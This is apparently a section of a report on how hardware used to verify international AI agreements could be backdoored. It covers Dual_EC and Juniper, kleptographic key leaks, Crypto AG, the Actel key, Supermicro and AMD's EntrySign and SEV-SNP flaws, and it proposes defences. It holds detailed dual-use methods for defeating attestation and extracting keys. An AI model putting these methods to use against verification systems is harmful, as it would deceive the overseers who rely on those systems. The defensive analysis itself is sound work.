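
This method requires photographing an extra layer. Distinguishing all four combinations takes up to four times the usual magnification, so it needs up to 16 times as many images as a layer of metal wiring. Sugawara and colleagues estimate that an AES circuit of about 15,000 gates needs 77 images at the lower magnification, which would mean 1,232 at the higher one. At the same rate, a verification chip of a million gates would need between 5,200 and 83,000 images. The lower magnification might be enough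 to detect this trojan, because Becker's frozen flip-flops would change the one combination that stands out at that level.

The test chip was made with a 180-nanometre process, which was already old. Sugawara and colleagues expected the method to work on chips made with newer processes but did not test this. Polishing also destroys the chip, so the inspector can check samples but not the chip used in the data centre.

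### Dual_EC: a weakness in the published design

Inspecting a chip under a microscope cannot reveal a flaw in the algorithm it implements. The best-known example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a pseudorandom generator that NIST published as a standard in 2006. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, trace the generator to the US National Security Agency (NSA), although the standard named only NIST staff as its authors.

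Dual_EC uses an elliptic curve, a set of points (*x*, *y*) that satisfy a certain equation. A rule defines how to add points, and adding *s* copies of a point *P* gives another point, *sP*. A computer can calculate *sP* quickly, but nobody knows a practical way to find *s* from *P* and *sP*.

The standard fixes two points, *P* and *Q*. The generator's secret state is a number *s*. Writing x(·) for the x-coordinate of a point, the generator in state *s*<sub>1</sub> does two calculations:

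output: *r*<sub>1</sub> = x(*s*<sub>1</sub>*Q*)

next state: *s*<sub>2</sub> = x(*s*<sub>1</sub>*P*)

It releases *r*<sub>1</sub> without its top 16 bits. An outsider who sees the output can't find *s*<sub>1</sub>, so the next state looks safe.

On this curve, however, there is always some number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. Suppose the attacker knows it. The curve's equation turns the x-coordinate *r*<sub>1</sub> back into a point *R*, which is either *s*<sub>1</sub>*Q* or its mirror image (the choice doesn't matter, because both lead to the same x-coordinate in the end). The attacker multiplies *R* by *d*:

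*dR* = *d*(*s*<sub>1</sub>*Q*) = *s*<sub>1</sub>(*dQ*) = *s*<sub>1</sub>*P*.

The x-coordinate of *s*<sub>1</sub>*P* is the next state, *s*<sub>2</sub>, from which the attacker can calculate every later output without ever learning *s*<sub>1</sub>.

The attacker can easily recover the 16 missing bits by trying all 65,536 possibilities. About half correspond to points on the curve, and the attacker uses the following bytes of output to identify the right one. Shumow and Ferguson presented this attack in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90* at a 2007 conference. In each of their experiments, 32 bytes of output identified the state uniquely.

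Anyone can create such a pair of points by choosing the secret number *d* first and calculating *Q* from it. Someone who picked *Q* at random would not know *d*, but the two points look the same either way. Shumow and Ferguson therefore said only that they didn't know how *Q* had been chosen, and did not allege that anyone had planted a backdoor.

Later documents make the innocent explanation hard to believe. Bernstein and colleagues reproduce an email of October 2004 in which John Kelsey of NIST asked where *Q* came from. Don Johnson, who had presented Dual_EC at a NIST workshop, replied that it was essentially the public key for some random private key. He added that *Q* could have been generated openly, but that the NSA had blocked the idea and did not allow public discussion of it. NIST eventually added an appendix explaining how users could generate their own points, but the same standard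 required products to use the NSA's points to get government certification. In 2013 the *New York Times* reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had engineered the weakness, and NIST withdrew its support for Dual_EC.

Bernstein and colleagues showed that the attack works on real software. They didn't have the NSA's *d*, so they put their own points into four widely used encryption libraries and attacked the connections. A 16-processor cluster needed less than three seconds for one library and about three hours in the hardest case for Microsoft's. OpenSSL was harder to attack because it mixed the time, a counter and other values into the state at each request, and the attacker had to guess them.

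### How someone replaced Juniper's constant

In 2008 the network equipment maker Juniper added Dual_EC to ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen devices. These devices encrypt traffic between offices, and US government agencies were among the buyers. Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) reports that Juniper's engineers knew about the suspected backdoor. According to a former intelligence official and three Juniper employees, the company included the algorithm because the Pentagon required it for some contracts.

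Juniper said that it used its own *Q* instead of the NSA's and passed the output of Dual_EC through a second generator before using it. In *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) reconstructed the code from dozens of firmware versions and found that neither safeguard gave much protection. Juniper has never explained how it produced its *Q*, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone knew the matching *d*. The second generator never ran, because its loop was supposed to repeat until a counter passed 31, but the routine that called Dual_EC had already set the same counter to 32.

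The 2008 release also made other changes that helped an attacker. The random number that the device sends unencrypted at the start of each connection grew from 20 bytes to 32, and the Dual_EC attack needs at least 26. The device also began generating these public numbers in advance, usually before the secret number for the same connection, so an eavesdropper could often work out the secret number from the public one. As far as Checkoway and colleagues know, Juniper's own engineers made all of these changes. Nobody can tell from the firmware alone whether they did so by accident.

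In 2012 someone else altered the source code, replacing Juniper's *Q* with a different one and updating the expected answer in the self-test. The change let whoever knew the new *d* read the traffic and shut out anyone who had known the old one. Bloomberg reported that hackers stole the source code from an engineer's computer and then got into the server on which Juniper prepared new releases. According to two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document, the hackers were from a group called APT 5 with links to the Chinese government. China's foreign ministry objected to accusations made without conclusive evidence, and CyberScoop notes that nobody has publicly confirmed who was responsible.

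Juniper discovered the change only in 2015. Its first repair put the old *Q* back, and the company removed Dual_EC the following year. To check that the attack was practical, Checkoway and colleagues bought a NetScreen device, installed a *Q* whose *d* they knew, and decrypted single connections using only the recorded packets.

Measuring the device's output would not have exposed the swap, because the numbers looked as random as before. Attestation would also have missed it, because Juniper's official releases contained the intruders' constant, so a device running them would have matched the vendor's reference value. The most useful check would have been to ask where the constant came from. Rival states can remove doubt about the origin of constants by deriving every constant in a chip from an agreed public text with a standard hash, so that neither side can choose the result.

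### Output that carries a key

Dual_EC is an example of kleptography, a term Adam Young and Moti Yung coined in 1996. A kleptographic device appears to follow its specification, but its output leaks secrets to the one party that holds a matching key. An older form of vendor sabotage had by then affected customers of the Swiss cipher-machine maker Crypto AG for decades. In *Cliptography*, Russell, Tang and colleagues (2015) point out that kleptographic output can be indistinguishable from that of a sound implementation, and that the attack is very general, working on any part of a system that uses randomness.

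Signatures are the natural place for it in a verification chip. In ECDSA, a widely used scheme, the chip picks a secret random number *k* for each message, called a nonce. Let *a* be the private key, *h* the hash of the message and *m* the size of the curve's group. The chip calculates a number *u* from *k* and publishes it together with

*v* = *k*<sup>−1</sup>(*h* + *ua*) mod *m*.

Everything in this equation is public except *k* and *a*. Anyone who learns *k* can therefore solve for the key:

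*a* = (*vk* − *h*)*u*<sup>−1</sup> mod *m*.

A trojan could calculate *k* from the message and a secret that the prover also holds. The prover would then need only one of the chip's daily reports to find the signing key. The report would be true, its signature would be valid, and the chip would send only what an unaltered chip sends.

In this simple version, an inspector who took the chip apart and found the shared secret could also recover the key. Kleptographic designs prevent this by storing only the attacker's public key on the chip. Taking the chip apart would still expose the sabotage, but it wouldn't let the inspector or a third country exploit it.

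A chip can also leak its key through its power use, as one of the always-on trojans in the previous section did. In their second experiment, Becker and colleagues altered an AES circuit designed to resist power measurements. The circuit combines its data with a random bit so that its power use does not follow the data. Changing the dopants in two gates created a brief short circuit whenever one particular signal was 1 and another was 0, regardless of the random bit. The gates still gave the right outputs. In simulated measurements, the power use that the attacker predicted from the correct key had a correlation of more than 0.99 with the circuit's power use. Common attacks by people who didn't know about the trojan worked no better than before.

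This kind of leak mostly helps the prover, because its staff can attach a meter to the chip's power supply and a verifier in another country usually can't. A battery or power filter inside the sealed enclosure would smooth out much of the signal, but it would have to come from a different supplier than the chip.

### What would protect the keys

The simplest defences apply to generators like Dual_EC, where the attacker must see some output. Checkoway and colleagues suggest hashing random numbers before publishing them and using separate generators for public and secret values. Shumow and Ferguson proposed discarding about half of each output instead of only 16 bits, or choosing a new random *Q* for each device. These changes are easy to make, but none of them protects against Becker's trojan, because that attacker needs only the chip's public key.

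With **deterministic signatures**, the chip calculates the nonce from the private key and the message by a fixed formula instead of choosing it at random, so an honest chip can produce only one signature for each message. ML-DSA, a newer standard designed to resist quantum computers, allows both this and a "hedged" variant that mixes in fresh randomness. *Zirah* (2026), which describes a hardware signing device, notes that the choice matters for fault attacks, in which someone disturbs a chip while it calculates. If a chip signs the same message twice with the same nonce and a voltage spike corrupts one of the calculations, the difference between the results can reveal the key. A prover with the chip in its own building is well placed to try this. The hedged variant makes the attack harder, but its randomness again gives a trojan somewhere to hide data.

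It is also difficult to confirm that a chip follows the formula. A chip that instead derives its nonces from a secret shared with the prover will give the same signature for the same message every time, just as a chip that follows the formula does. Only someone who has the private key can tell the difference. Inspectors could load test keys into sample chips and compare each signature with one from independent software, but a trojan that activates only on a trigger would pass.

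Drawing **randomness from both parties** counters an altered random number generator. In *Kleptography trapdoor free cryptographic protocols*, Kovalenko and Kudin (2018) even suggest that devices should have no random source of their own, because a hidden leak needs one. *Malicious Cryptography* reports that the known backdoors in generating RSA keys, another common type, fail when a seed determines half of the bits of the public number.

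For a key on an elliptic curve, the chip, the prover and the verifier can generate secret numbers *a*, *b* and *c* respectively. They publish *aG*, *bG* and *cG*, where *G* is the curve's standard point. The prover and the verifier then give their secret numbers to the chip, which uses *a* + *b* + *c* as its private key. The public key must equal *aG* + *bG* + *cG*, so anyone can add the three points to check that the chip used all the contributions. Even if the vendor has told the prover what *a* will be, the prover still lacks *c*. Each party has to publish a hash of its point before seeing the other points. Otherwise, the last party to publish could choose its point so that the total is a public key whose private key it already knows.

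The verifier must also get *c* into the chip without the prover seeing it, and the prover must get *b* in without the verifier seeing it. They would probably have to load the numbers by hand before the chip goes into the data centre. Doing the same for every nonce would be much harder, because the verifier's share would have to arrive over the prover's network without the prover being able to read it. The finished chip also holds the whole key, so a trojan can still leak it through power use or signatures. *Cliptography* gives a signature scheme that stays unforgeable even if an attacker has subverted all of its algorithms, including key generation. But that result covers only what the algorithms output, not what an attacker could learn by measuring the chip's power use.

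If a chip generates its keys after delivery, no copy exists at the factory or the loading station. Both sides would have to watch the chip produce its public key, because otherwise the prover could present a key from another device. This doesn't help if the foundry has already weakened the random number generator, and an update can weaken a sound generator later. Google researchers, for example, loaded forged microcode that made AMD processors return a fixed "random" number. Replacing the key every month would limit the damage from a single leak. But an attacker who had made the generator's output constant could work out each new key in a minute or two, so new keys are worth having only if part of their randomness comes from outside the chip.

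## Backdoors found or alleged in real products: Crypto AG, the Actel chip and Supermicro

Researchers built most of the trojans described so far, and knew what they had built and why. Someone who finds an oddity in a commercial product has to work out what it is and why it is there, and may never learn both. Internal files prove that intelligence agencies weakened the cipher machines of the Swiss company Crypto AG. Researchers found a hidden way into a chip from the American company Actel, but people still disagree about what it was for. Reports of spy chips on servers from Supermicro, another American company, rest on anonymous sources, and nobody has shown one of the chips in public.

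### Crypto AG, a neutral vendor with hidden owners

Boris Hagelin, a Swedish engineer, opened Crypto AG in Switzerland in 1952 to sell machines that encrypted diplomatic and military messages. According to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, a history that draws on leaked intelligence files, Hagelin already had an informal understanding with American codebreakers that he would sell his best machines only to countries they approved. In 1960 he signed a written agreement with the CIA, which paid him for the lost sales. In June 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the company for about $7 million. The BND gave up its half in 1994, and the CIA remained the owner until the company sold its business in 2018.

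The agencies weakened the machines in several ways. They agreed to rewrite the instruction manuals to give different customers different ideas of how to use a machine securely. In 1965 Peter Jenks, an NSA mathematician, changed a mechanical model so that its movements took longer to repeat but followed a pattern the NSA could exploit. The longer cycle looked like an improvement, and Crypto AG advertised the new version as more secure.

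Jenks then did the same for electronic machines, which produced their streams of apparently random bits with shift registers. A shift register is a row of *n* memory cells that hold one bit each. At every step the bits move along one place, the last one leaves as output, and a new bit enters at the other end. The new bit is the sum of certain cells, with 1 + 1 counted as 0:

*s*<sub>*t*+*n*</sub> = *c*<sub>1</sub>*s*<sub>*t*+*n*−1</sub> + … + *c*<sub>*n*</sub>*s*<sub>*t*</sub> (mod 2),

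where each *c* is 1 if the designer connected that cell and 0 if not. The machine encrypts a message by adding this output to it, bit by bit.

A well-chosen register of 16 cells runs for 65,535 steps before it repeats, and its output looks random. But every output bit gives an eavesdropper one simple equation in the unknown *c*s, and 2*n* bits in a row are enough to solve for all of them. For 16 cells, that is 32 bits, or four characters of a message whose wording the eavesdropper can guess. Real machines combined registers in more complicated ways, which let the NSA choose a combination that it could break but most customers couldn't. In 1979 Jürg Spörndli, a Crypto AG engineer who did not know the secret, found that 100 characters of known text were enough to break the company's main product line, of which it had sold more than 1,700 machines.

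Most of the machines therefore relied on an algorithm that someone with enough computing power and knowledge of the design could break, rather than on a separate hidden mechanism. One voice encryptor, however, hid the key in the signal it sent at the start of each transmission. That is much riskier for the vendor, because a transmitted key can't pass for a mistake the way a weak algorithm can.

Crypto AG sold to more than 120 countries, according to a Washington Post investigation that the Daily Herald reprinted. NATO members, Sweden and Switzerland were at first supposed to get secure machines, but the NSA gradually removed Spain, Greece, Italy, Türkiye and others from that group. By 1977 the NSA was reading about 57% of the enciphered messages it intercepted. Crypto Museum reports an estimate that this share would have been 29% or less without Crypto AG.

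### What happened when customers complained

Several customers found the weaknesses. Italy and Egypt had discovered one by 1976, and the Argentine navy found the flaw in the main product line four months after Spörndli did. The company usually responded by supplying an improved algorithm from the NSA, which was harder to break than the old one but which the NSA could still break. When Egypt complained about another machine in 1978, Spörndli wrote a fix that would have shut the NSA out. After an internal fight, Egypt received the NSA's version instead.

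After the Falklands War of 1982, Argentina learned that American and British intelligence had broken its ciphers. Kjell Ove Widman, Crypto AG's mathematician and a secret partner of the agencies, flew to Buenos Aires and blamed an old analogue voice scrambler. The Argentines accepted this explanation and kept buying from the company.

In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman who knew nothing of the operation. After his release he told the press that the machines had backdoors. Swiss federal police questioned the company's board and examined machines, but found no evidence. A Swiss parliamentary committee reported in 2020 that the government had known about the operation since at least 1993 and had used the intelligence it produced. Given that knowledge, the police may have missed the weakness, or someone may not have wanted them to find it.

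The proof eventually came from documents. In 1995 the *Baltimore Sun* published the minutes of a 1975 meeting at which an NSA cryptographer had discussed designs with Crypto AG's staff, but the company dismissed the allegations as "pure invention". In February 2020 German, American and Swiss journalists published the story from internal CIA and BND documents, almost fifty years after the two agencies bought the company.

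States that want a neutral vendor for verification chips have reason to study how the agencies hid their ownership. A Liechtenstein law firm fronted for the owners without knowing who they were, using bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds them. The German company Siemens was ready to pose as the owner if anyone asked. A later chief executive cited the anonymous holding company as proof that no outsider could be involved. The parties to an agreement could refuse to buy from any company whose owners they can't identify, but a government can also compel a company it doesn't own.

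Buying from a second supplier might not have helped Crypto AG's customers. The CIA also owned Omnisec, another Swiss maker, and Crypto Museum lists more than a dozen other companies as under Western control. When Egypt left Crypto AG, it switched to an Austrian company on that list. A customer in 1980 had no good way to find out which vendors were independent.

Open standards helped more, because by the late 1980s the agencies struggled to design weak algorithms that would survive academic cryptographers' scrutiny. Using AES and a standard signature scheme in a verification chip would rule out most of what Crypto AG did. A dishonest vendor would have to hide the weakness in constants, random numbers or the silicon.

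### The hidden key in the Actel chip

The ProASIC3 is an FPGA that Actel launched in 2005, before Microsemi acquired the company. Actel also sold a military version, which differed mainly in tolerating higher temperatures. The customer's design sits in memory inside the chip, and Actel advertised that nobody could read it back out, because the chip had no circuitry for doing so.

Skorobogatov and Woods (2012), in *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*, tested that claim through the chip's JTAG port, a standard connection that manufacturers use for testing. Actel didn't publish the port's commands, but its free design software wrote some of them into programming files. After learning those commands, the researchers sent the chip every other possible command and measured the length of each one's data register. A command that does nothing normally has a one-bit register.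 Many undocumented commands had longer ones, so they had to be doing something.

One of them required a 128-bit key. Nobody can try all 2<sup>128</sup> keys, but the chip's power use changed very slightly when part of a guess was right, so the researchers could find the key piece by piece. The chip's designers had protected the key against this attack with an unstable clock and low-power transistors. Skorobogatov and Woods estimated that the attack would take 2,000 years with an ordinary oscilloscope. They built their own instrument, which compared the signals from successive guesses and measured a band of 20 kilohertz instead of 200 megahertz. Electronic noise grows with the square root of the bandwidth, so the narrower band alone reduced it about a hundredfold. The instrument's parts cost less than $100, and it found the key in 32 hours.

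The key unlocked the chip's factory test and debugging mode, which allowed protected memory to be rewritten. According to Skorobogatov and Woods's conference slides, the key alone did not give access to the customer's design. They could read the design only after working out what the individual bits in the control registers did. They also report that devices of the same type usually share their keys, so an attacker who extracts a key from one chip may be able to unlock many others.

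eeNews Europe's *Microsemi tackles FPGA security worries* reports that Microsemi denied any "designed feature" for bypassing the customer's security. The company acknowledged a facility for factory testing and failure analysis, but said it was disabled in every chip shipped and could be opened only with the customer's own passcode. This conflicts with the researchers' finding that the hidden key worked even on a chip the customer had locked. Skorobogatov writes in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research* that Microsemi later went through the findings with the researchers and confirmed that they had found the factory test interface.

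Whether this is a backdoor depends partly on how the word is defined. Skorobogatov and Woods accept that most chips have undocumented test commands, but they reserve the word for commands that give access to data the customer was told nobody could read. They also found traces of the feature in Actel's design software, which they take as proof that somebody put it in the chip deliberately. Robert Graham, in Errata Security's *Bogus story* (2012), replied that manufacturers often leave debugging functions in chips and lock the dangerous ones with a key. He bet that Actel knew about the function and thought of it as a debugging aid.

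These accounts are compatible. The traces in the software and the care Actel took to protect the key are good evidence that it designed the feature. But a company would take the same care to keep thieves from using a test mode. Graham later accepted a reader's point that the advertising was the worst part, since Actel had promised buyers that no such access existed.

After a draft of the paper leaked in May 2012, news reports soon blamed China. Skorobogatov and Woods said they had never accused China, but their earlier letter to government officials had described the product as an American military chip "manufactured in China" with a backdoor "inserted by the manufacturer". Graham thought it very unlikely that a Chinese factory had added such a complex function, although a factory might be able to reactivate one that the designers had meant to disable.

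An inspector could use the same scan on a verification chip. JTAG commands are usually 4 to 32 bits long. At a thousand commands a second, trying every 8-bit command takes a quarter of a second, and trying every 32-bit command takes about 50 days. The scan is better at catching careless vendors than hostile ones, because a hostile designer could make a function respond only to a particular series of commands, and the number of possible series is practically unlimited.

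### Supermicro and the missing chip

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese military operatives had put tiny chips on server motherboards made in China for Supermicro. The chips supposedly gave them access to more than 30 American companies, including Apple and Amazon. The story relied on 17 anonymous sources, including six current and former senior national security officials (The Intercept, 2019).

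Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the story in unusually specific terms, which Krebs (2018), a security journalist, thought left them little room to backtrack. The Verge (2018) reported that Apple repeated its denial in a letter to two congressional committees, and misleading Congress can be a crime. The US Department of Homeland Security also disputed the story, and the NSA called itself "befuddled", according to Data Center Dynamics. Fortune (2021) reported that one of the few sources named in the story disavowed it.

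The best reason to doubt the Supermicro story is that no one has publicly produced one of the chips. Schneier (2018), in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, argued that if large numbers of motherboards carried malicious chips, a photograph of one would have appeared by then. If 30 companies had such boards and each had only a 10% chance of leaking a photograph, the chance that none appeared would be about 4%. The argument is weaker if most of the companies never found the chips, or if a single secrecy order bound them all. Schneier also pointed out that spies have easier and less conspicuous ways to get into network equipment.

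The same reporters returned to the subject in *The Long Hack* (Robertson and Riley, 2021), which described three incidents: altered startup code that sent data from thousands of Pentagon servers to China in 2010, malware that reached Intel through a supplier's update site in 2014, and an FBI warning about an added chip in 2015. Only the last involves new hardware. The other two are more believable, since intruders did something similar to Juniper's software, but the public evidence for them is no better. The security researcher Matt Tait, quoted in Fortune, objected to the third- and fourth-hand sourcing and urged Bloomberg to publish any documents it had.

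The allegation remains unproven, and the large-scale version from 2018 is probably wrong. Even so, Supermicro moved manufacturing out of China because its customers were worried, according to Data Center Dynamics.

### Intercepted parcels and undocumented commands

The evidence that the NSA altered equipment on its way to customers is much better. An internal NSA document from 2010, which the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014, describes how staff diverted shipments of servers and routers to a secret location, installed hidden "beacons", repacked the equipment and sent it on. One beacon made contact several months later. A photograph with the document shows people opening a Cisco box. An attacker can do this without the manufacturer's knowledge and can target a single customer.

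To protect the traffic-hashing chip, the parties could order many more units than they need and then, after delivery, pick one at random to install. An interceptor would then have to alter most of the shipment to be confident of success, and inspectors could take apart some of the spares.

A 2025 case more closely resembles Actel's. Researchers at the Spanish security company Tarlogic found 29 undocumented commands in the ESP32, a cheap Bluetooth and Wi-Fi chip that its Chinese maker, Espressif, had sold by the billion. Among other things, the commands could read and write the chip's memory. Tarlogic first called them a backdoor, but changed this to "hidden feature" after other specialists objected that an attacker would already need control of the device's software to use them. Espressif replied that they were debugging commands that nobody could reach by radio, and promised an update to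 remove access to them. Nothing suggests that Espressif meant them for spying.

Two other accusations from 2025 are closer to the Supermicro story in the quality of their public evidence. China questioned Nvidia about backdoors in its H20 chips (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*) but published no technical proof, and Nvidia denied that there were any backdoors. In the United States, Reuters reported that experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese-made solar power inverters, but its two unnamed sources would not identify the manufacturers.

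### Why silicon rarely reveals intent

| Case | Evidence that the hidden function or weakness existed | Evidence of its purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | Customers and engineers broke the ciphers | Internal CIA and BND documents |
| NSA interception | An internal NSA document and photograph | The same document |
| Actel ProASIC3 | Researchers extracted the key; Microsemi confirmed a test interface | Traces in Actel's software, which would fit a test function too |
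| ESP32 | Researchers found the commands; Espressif confirmed them | Espressif's explanation |
| Supermicro | Anonymous sources | Anonymous sources |

In every case where the purpose is beyond serious doubt, the proof came from documents. The same gates could be a backdoor, a test function or a bug, depending on whether the designer wanted secret access, wanted to find faults or made a mistake. *A Survey of Chip-Based Hardware Backdoors* (Sahu, 2024) also describes "bugdoors", which are deliberate flaws that look accidental. It gives this disguise as one reason why confirmed hardware backdoors are so rare, along with the difficulty of finding them, the risk to the attacker and the industry's reluctance to talk about them.

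How much a flaw counts against a vendor depends on how often honest vendors make the same mistake. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 10% chance that a vendor is hostile, and that a hostile vendor's chip would certainly contain an exploitable flaw. If half of all honest chips contain one too, finding a flaw raises the probability of hostility only to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or 18%. If only one honest chip in twenty does, finding one raises it to 69%. Honest mistakes are rarer in simple, carefully checked chips, so a flaw in such a chip is stronger evidence that the vendor is hostile. These chips also have fewer places to hide a trojan.

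A verifier may learn more from how a vendor responds to a complaint than from the chip itself. Crypto AG rejected its own engineer's stronger repair and sent customers a weaker one. A verifier that finds a flaw could propose a repair, or choose one jointly with the prover, and see whether the vendor accepts it. A vendor that refused would have to state its technical objections. Those objections might be good, so a refusal would not prove guilt.

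The accuser also has to show who is responsible. If the hidden function appears in the design files, the likely source is the designer or the company that sold it the IP core. If the function appears only in the silicon, the foundry is more likely to be responsible. The verifier can make this comparison only if it received the design files before the dispute, because otherwise the vendor could edit them to support its account.

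A state may find it hard to use even good evidence of a backdoor, because publishing it may expose a spy or a secret inspection technique. The accused state can also claim that the accuser altered the chip, and this is hard to disprove if the chip has spent a month in the accuser's laboratory. To prepare for such a dispute, both sides could seal chips from every batch in containers that neither can open alone, and examine them together if one side makes an accusation. If the sealed chips also contain the hidden function, the accuser didn't add it after delivery.

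An agreement could require the vendor to declare every function of a verification chip, including test commands, and treat any undeclared function as a breach whatever its purpose. This would avoid much of the argument about intent, because the accuser would only have to demonstrate the function on a sealed chip. Actel's hidden key and the ESP32's commands would both have broken such a rule.

The rule would also catch honest vendors who forgot to declare something, and a state looking for an excuse to leave the agreement could exploit that. It would be safer to start by replacing the chip and rechecking the reports it had signed, with heavier penalties only for a vendor that refused or left something out again. Complete declarations are realistic for a small chip that does one job, but the vendor of an AI chip with circuits bought from many companies may not know everything the chip can do.

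## Control through updates: the AMD microcode signature flaw

Comparing a disputed chip with sealed ones from the same batch helps only if the chip's functions stay the same after delivery, but vendors can change how most processors work through signed updates. Besides the firmware, they can often update the microcode, which specifies the smaller steps a processor takes to carry out a complex instruction, such as generating a random number. According to *The Angry Path to Zen*, a talk hosted by the German hacker association Chaos Computer Club, AMD processors have had updatable microcode since at least 2003.

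A vendor that holds the signing key for updates can compromise a chip without putting a trojan in the silicon. It can deliver a clean chip, let inspectors take samples apart, and later send one customer an update that falsifies the chip's reports. It could also send every customer the same update, with code that misbehaves only on a chip with a particular serial number. Altered microcode leaves little evidence because the processor keeps it in memory that is erased when the power goes off, so the machine has to reload it at every start.

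Anyone who can forge the vendor's signature has the same power. In 2025 five Google researchers published EntrySign, a way to forge AMD's signature on microcode updates for its processors.

### How the signature check failed

A digital signature normally covers a hash of a file, so a signature on one file is also valid for any other file with the same hash. The scheme is safe only if nobody can construct two such files. According to Solar Designer's mailing-list post *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025), which quotes Google's explanation, AMD calculated its hashes with CMAC, an algorithm designed for a different purpose.

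CMAC lets two parties who share a secret key *K* confirm that a message came from one of them. It splits the message into blocks *M*<sub>1</sub>, *M*<sub>2</sub> and so on, and encrypts them in a chain:

*C*<sub>*i*</sub> = AES<sub>*K*</sub>(*C*<sub>*i*−1</sub> ⊕ *M*<sub>*i*</sub>),

where ⊕ adds two strings bit by bit without carrying. Apart from a small adjustment to the last block, the final *C* is the result. Someone who doesn't know *K* can't predict it. Someone who does can calculate every value in the chain, and can also work out a block that brings an altered message back to the original result. AMD's real signature then fits the altered message too.

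Every processor calculates the hash itself, so it must contain the key, and extracting the key from one chip compromises all the others that share it. The researchers found that the key in an old Zen 1 processor was the example key printed in NIST's own description of CMAC. AMD had kept using it until at least Zen 4. A better key would only have delayed the attack, since Google's team lists several ways to extract one, including using an electron microscope and measuring power use.

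The chip used CMAC both on the contents of an update and on the public key that came with it. The researchers could therefore make a public key that the chip accepted as AMD's, and could alter updates so that they matched an existing signature.

Google's first advisory covered Zen 1 to Zen 4. AMD added Zen 5 to its security bulletin in April 2025, so the affected server chips run from the EPYC 7001 series to the 9005 series. MiTAC Computing's *AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025), which reproduces a second AMD bulletin, states that AMD had received no reports of real attacks. This is only mildly reassuring, because to notice an attack, a victim would have had to examine the microcode while the machine was running.

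The public evidence fits an ordinary engineering mistake. But the first Zen processors went on sale in 2017, so any intelligence agency that noticed the flaw early could have exploited it for years without AMD's help.

### A random number that was always 4

Google's demonstration altered RDRAND, the instruction that programs use to get random numbers, so that it always returned 4. According to the advisory that Solar Designer reproduces, the researchers also made the processor mark each number as invalid, so that correctly written software would reject it. An attacker would leave the numbers marked as valid and choose a sequence that looked random. The result would be much like Becker's weakened generator, but the attacker would not need an accomplice at the foundry.

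The attacker needs administrator control of the whole server. That is a substantial barrier for a criminal who rents part of a cloud machine, but a prover has this control over every server in its own data centre.

The flaw matters for attestation because of SEV-SNP, a feature of AMD's servers that is supposed to protect a customer's software from the server's owner. The software runs in a virtual machine, an isolated environment that behaves like a separate computer. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the feature, explains that the attestation report contains a measurement of what the server loaded into the virtual machine at launch.

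That measurement can be correct even if the processor executes the software wrongly. For example, altered microcode could make a program that the verifier approved for hashing training data produce false hashes, and the attestation would still show that the server had loaded the program unchanged.

### The repair and its limits

AMD sent its customers a fix 83 days after Google reported the flaw. It replaces CMAC with a secure hash function. An update to a separate security processor installs the new check before the main processor can load altered microcode. The fix also raises a version number in the attestation report, so a remote verifier can refuse to trust servers without the fix.

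Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) explains that a complete repair needs an update to the BIOS, the firmware that starts the computer, and that this update has to come from the computer's or motherboard's manufacturer rather than AMD. Machines without this update can't load microcode in the new format, so they have to stay on the last compatible release, from October 2025, and miss later repairs.

A prover who wants to keep the flaw could simply refuse the update, so the verifier has to rely on the version number. AMD protects it with a chain of hashes. Each chip holds a secret root seed, *S*<sub>255</sub>, and calculates the rest in descending order:

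*S*<sub>*v*−1</sub> = Hash(*S*<sub>*v*</sub>).

In simplified form, firmware version *v* receives *S*<sub>*v*</sub> and derives its signing key from it. Nobody can reverse the hash, so an attacker who controls version 5 can't calculate the key for version 6. But anyone who gets the root seed can calculate the key for every version.

Shen and Qin used only software to extract the root seed from Milan, a 2021 generation of AMD server processors (*Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, 2026). They first exploited a mistake in the permanent startup code to run their own code on the security processor. The seed is stored in fuses, tiny components that can change from 0 to 1 but never back. The chip blocked their code from reading these fuses but allowed it to set them to 1. Setting a fuse changes the chip's attestation key at the next restart only if the fuse was 0. By observing which attempts changed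 the key, Shen and Qin recovered all 256 bits of the seed. They could then forge reports for any firmware version, including versions AMD had not released.

This method leaves every fuse set to 1, so the chip can no longer produce its original key. A remote verifier wouldn't notice, because the prover could sign with the copied key. But an inspector who tested the chip on trusted equipment would find that its key no longer matched AMD's certificate.

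AMD replied that no action was necessary on the fuses, because the attack first needs the startup flaw, which AMD had disclosed in 2021. The attack does need that flaw, but AMD can't change the startup code in the Milan chips it has already sold. Zen 4 and Zen 5 have an extra check that blocks the attack's first step. Shen and Qin also cite earlier researchers who extracted the same seed by disturbing the chip's voltage. Designers of confidential computing usually exclude such physical attacks from their threat model, but designers of AI agreements can't, because the prover has the servers in its own building.

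### Processors that the owner does not control

The AMD Secure Processor, which produces these reports, is a small ARM processor inside the main chip. It starts before the main cores and has the highest privileges in the system. It manages the memory encryption keys and can access the memory controllers and the fuses. Other data-centre hardware has comparable controllers.

| Controller | What it can reach | What outsiders have inspected | Can the owner switch it off? |
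|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Management Engine | Main memory; on some models, the network | Much of the firmware, by reverse engineering | Mostly, through a setting that Intel did not document |
| AMD Secure Processor | Memory, encryption keys, fuses | Source code that AMD published in part; other code by reverse engineering | No, because the main cores need it to start |
| Controllers in Nvidia GPUs | The GPU's memory and the scheduling of its work | The driver's published source, but not the controllers' own | No, on the newest models |
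| Server management controller | Power, settings and firmware of the whole server | Some open-source versions; others by reverse engineering | Sometimes, at the cost of remote management |

Researchers at the security company Positive Technologies found the Intel setting in 2017. It stops most of the Management Engine soon after the computer starts. Intel said it added the setting at the request of computer makers whose customers were evaluating a US government security programme. Other buyers had the same engine and didn't know they could turn it off.

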